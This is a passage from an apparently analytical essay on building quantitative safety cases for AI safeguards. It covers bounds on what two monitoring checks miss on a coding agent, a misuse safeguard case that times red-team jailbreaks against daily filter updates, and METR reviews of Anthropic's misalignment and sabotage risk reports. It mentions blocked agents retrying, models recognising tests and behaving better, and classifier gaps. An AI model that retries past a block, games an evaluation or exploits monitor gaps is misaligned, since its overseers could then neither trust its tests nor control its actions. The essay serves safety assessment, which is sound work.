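| Dependence: check 2 misses at most a third of what check 1 misses | Running check 2 on check 1's misses | The test contains too few hard cases |
| Retries: a blocked agent tries again at most half the time, with no better chance of success | Blocking an agent repeatedly in a sandbox | The agent recognises the test and behaves better |
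| Completeness: the formula leaves out nothing important | Independent review; past incidents | A kind of failure that nobody thought of |

The rest is arithmetic:

1. Both checks miss at most 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.04 of the actions they examine.
2. The risk ratio for a single attempt is at most 1 − 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.107.
3. With retries, it is at most 0.107 / (1 − 0.893 × 0.5) = 0.194.

The argument does not depend on the checks being independent. If they were independent, check 2 would miss 20 percent of the actions that check 1 missed, but the third claim allows it to miss up to 33 percent.

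If blocked agents never tried again, the designer could drop the claim about dependence, because the risk ratio would be at most 0.182 even if check 2 caught nothing that check 1 missed. That is below the 0.2 needed for a fivefold reduction. But if half of the blocked agents try again, the bound rises to 0.307, so the fivefold claim needs evidence about check 2.

Some claims are much easier to support with evidence than others. If the running example's values are correct, a test with about 1,500 planted actions would have a four-in-five chance of establishing the claim about misses with 95 percent confidence. The 150 or so actions that check 1 missed would be more than enough to test for dependence. Establishing the coverage claim that way would take about 900 real harmful actions, which would require about 900,000 tasks to observe. Before release, the designer will probably have to support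 that claim with an inspection of the routes and records from an older agent.

Even with 95 percent confidence in each of the first four claims, the designer can guarantee only 80 percent confidence that all four are true. To guarantee 95 percent overall, the designer would need almost 99 percent confidence in each claim. No test can establish a confidence level for the completeness claim.

### When is a model good enough to be evidence?

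Lee and colleagues judge model-based evidence by whether it has transparent assumptions, calibration and sensitivity analysis. For the two checks, transparency means publishing the formula and its inputs, so readers can see, for example, whether it includes retries. Calibration means comparing the model with real results and correcting it where they differ. Until the agent is in use, the designer can do this only for parts of the model or for an earlier agent.

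Sensitivity analysis shows which claims a reviewer should examine most closely. Suppose half of blocked agents retry and everything else is at its best estimate. Check 1's miss probability could rise from 0.1 to 0.32 before the fivefold claim failed, but coverage could fall only from 0.95 to about 0.91. A reviewer with one day should therefore spend it looking for uncovered routes.

Regulators of automated vehicles have more detailed criteria for simulations, because manufacturers can't stage every dangerous situation on a test track. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows simulated tests if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. Assessors consider what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need,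 and whether it suits its purpose.

The manufacturer has to document the simulator's assumptions and known limits, where its data came from, and how the team manages new versions. It also has to check the code for errors, find the most influential parameters by sensitivity analysis, and compare simulated results with physical tests. These requirements should be stricter when an error would have worse consequences or when the decision relies more on the simulator. A simulator that provides most of the evidence for releasing a driverless car needs far better validation than one that only helps engineers choose which track tests to run.

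Scheerer's steering study would not meet these standards, because there was no real car to compare the simulation with. OpenAI's replays of past conversations come closer, because the company compared its forecasts with real use. But a good match is evidence that a simulator is accurate only under similar conditions. A simulator that is accurate on dry roads may be wrong about snow, and one that accurately predicts how often a chatbot lies about its tools may be wrong about how often a coding agent deletes files.

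### A safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a complete case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm, for example by developing a pathogen. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The safeguards include refusal training, input and output filters, identity checks and account bans. According to the argument, some people will get past these safeguards, but doing so will take long enough that most who try will give up.

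The safeguard evaluation measures how long an attacker would take to get around the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests like those an attacker would need to make. The developer pays a red team to try to get useful answers to these requests despite the safeguards, and records how many each member gets answered and how long that takes. The developer doesn't ban members during the test, so it adds the delay that a ban would have caused, which a separate test measures.

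The test conditions have to match the real service, including in details that are easy to overlook. In the example, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past them. A real attacker could use only about three answers a day, but a red-team member with a working jailbreak could complete the entire set of test requests before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests.

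**The uplift model** converts the time cost into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with no assistant and again with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds. To get the success curve for the protected assistant, the developer shifts the curve for an unprotected one. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to evade the safeguards for r requests, then

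p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker learns the same things but takes longer.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 attempts a year, each by a different attacker. Of these attackers, 60 give up after 30 days, 30 after 90 days, and 10 after 180 days. Every 30 days of work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success without the assistant, and 5 points with an unprotected assistant.

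| Situation | Successful attacks per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2.1 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Every day of useful work costs two more days of evasion | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Finding a jailbreak takes 20 days, then it works for every request | 7.2 | 5.1 |

In the third row, the safeguards reduce successful attacks threefold but reduce the *added* attacks sixfold, so a safety case has to specify which reduction it refers to. A short test would not distinguish the last two rows. In both, someone who gives up after 30 days spends 20 of them on evasion, but the added risk is more than three times higher in the last row. A developer who tests for a month and guesses the rest of the curve could easily pick the wrong row. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuing to test after release, with some red-team members searching for months.

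Under the **response plan**, the developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keeps testing the safeguards after release, and corrects any problem within a month. To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers needed time to complete their attacks. The plan would not help with a coding agent that can delete a company's files in seconds, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open question.

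Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chance of success without the assistant. They also use tests of the unprotected assistant to estimate how much it would help attackers. The evasion time is the only input that comes from testing the safeguards. The model also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, that the assistant affects only how long an attack takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards.

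Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, if the assistant's release encouraged 50 more people to try, the added attacks in the third row would rise from 1.4 to 3.15 a year. A developer can allow for this by assuming more attempts, but making a pessimistic choice for every input may produce an estimate too high to be useful, a danger Clymer and colleagues call "crying wolf".

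### Which systems can designers analyse before release?

Scheerer proposes four classes of systems with AI components, according to when designers can give assurances about a required property:

| Class | When designers can tell whether the system has the property |
|---|---|
| Statically analysable | Before release |
| Monitor-analysable | Before release for most situations; monitors must cover the rest during use |
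| A-posteriori analysable | Only during use, or afterwards from the logs |
| Non-analysable | Never reliably |

A system can belong to either of the first two classes only if a monitor can tell, at least some of the time, whether the AI component is working properly. Designers must also be able to explore enough of the situations the system could face, and have accurate models of the system, its surroundings and how the two change together. If any of these conditions can't be met, a safety-critical system generally needs both a monitor and a safe way to stop, or it falls into the last class.

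One of Scheerer's examples is an automatic emergency braking system analysed by Dreossi and colleagues, who simulated it once with a perfect obstacle detector and once with a detector that was always wrong. At speeds and distances where both versions had the same outcome, the quality of the detector didn't matter, so they only had to search the remaining region for images that fool the neural network. Scheerer considers this system monitor-analysable because parts of that region stay unexplored. Like interval analysis, the method uses the two extremes and needs no estimate of the detector's miss rate.

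Scheerer classified cars, robots and aircraft systems, but not language-model agents. An unrestricted coding agent faces too many possible situations to meet the condition about exploring them. Its checker can recognise some harmful actions, and the agent can stop and ask the user, so it would be a-posteriori analysable at best. Even that classification is generous for irreversible actions such as deleting files, because stopping after the checker has missed one doesn't undo it.

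The strength of a safety case also depends on the property it covers. Static analysis could show that "the agent never writes outside the project folder" if a short, simple program enforces this, but it can't show that "the agent never does anything its user would object to". A designer can therefore write a strong safety case for the narrow property, but still has to argue that enforcing it prevents most of the harm. The fivefold claim falls between these two properties in difficulty, because supporting it requires only a realistic sample of harmful actions.

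Scheerer calls the classes preliminary and the classification highly subjective, so a developer should not treat a favourable class as proof. In Scheerer's sketch of a safety case, design-time analysis supports the top claim alongside monitoring during use and the ability to shut down safely.

### Agreeing with a conclusion for different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of a structured argument about risk. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on goals their developers did not intend, makes eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

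In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

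How long the conclusion lasts depends on why the risk is low. If it is low because the models can't do much damage, the conclusion no longer holds once the company trains a more capable model, even if every safeguard stays in place. Similarly, the two checks may have a good record only because the agent rarely attempts anything harmful.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

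METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A safety case needs separate arguments about whether the risk is low and whether the threshold has been crossed, because an early-warning threshold is designed to be crossed while the risk is still low.

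### False precision and hidden numbers

The argument for the two checks produced a bound of 0.194. Readers could easily take the third decimal place seriously, but nobody knows the inputs that precisely. A number can also make an argument look more scientific than it is, as with the narrow forecast of humans losing control of AI. Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, although they think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

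Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the assumptions, though. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take this to mean a 55 percent chance and another an 80 percent chance. These correspond to risk ratios of 0.45 and 0.2, and only the second is a fivefold reduction in risk.

Verbal arguments can also hide an assumption of independence. Anthropic supports its claim that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are at least partly independent, but they may not be. If earlier and current models both behaved well because they recognised the tests,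 these two lines of evidence would share a flaw. If the argument were written as a formula, a reviewer could point to where the dependence should appear.

Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing new evidence instead of auditing structured safety cases. She is right that a tidy argument can't make up for missing measurements. But the table of claims for the two checks shows which measurements are missing, so writing a safety case can help plan the investigation she wants.

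A designer can reduce the danger of false precision by giving ranges for measured values, labelling the rest as assumptions, and stating how wrong each could be before the decision would change. For example, the designer could replace "0.069" with "at least fivefold, provided that coverage is above 93 percent", which is less impressive but which a reviewer can check.

### When should field data reopen the case?

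The designer should decide before release which observations would reopen the safety case, because afterwards it is tempting to explain each one away. Suppose the company using the two checks investigates the first 100 harmful actions that its agents attempt. If coverage is 93 percent, about seven should have bypassed the checks, and the chance that twelve or more did is less than 5 percent. Twelve would therefore be a reasonable threshold for withdrawing the coverage claim. The company might choose a lower one, because the checks don't record actions that bypass them, so investigators will overlook some.

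Some changes to a system should reopen its safety case even if nothing has failed. A new model, tool or default setting can make the old test results irrelevant. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. The owner of such an application needs a way to detect the change, or the safety case may no longer describe the system in use.

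Favorable evidence from deployment should also count, but often for less than it seems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and drew some confidence from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. This is fair evidence against frequent failures, but much weaker evidence against a model that would misbehave only when given an unusual opportunity.

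Sometimes the new information is about the safeguard itself. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Counting harmful outcomes might never have revealed this gap, because serious attempts are so rare. A company can look for gaps by sending a harmless test action along every route each day and checking that the safeguard recorded it.
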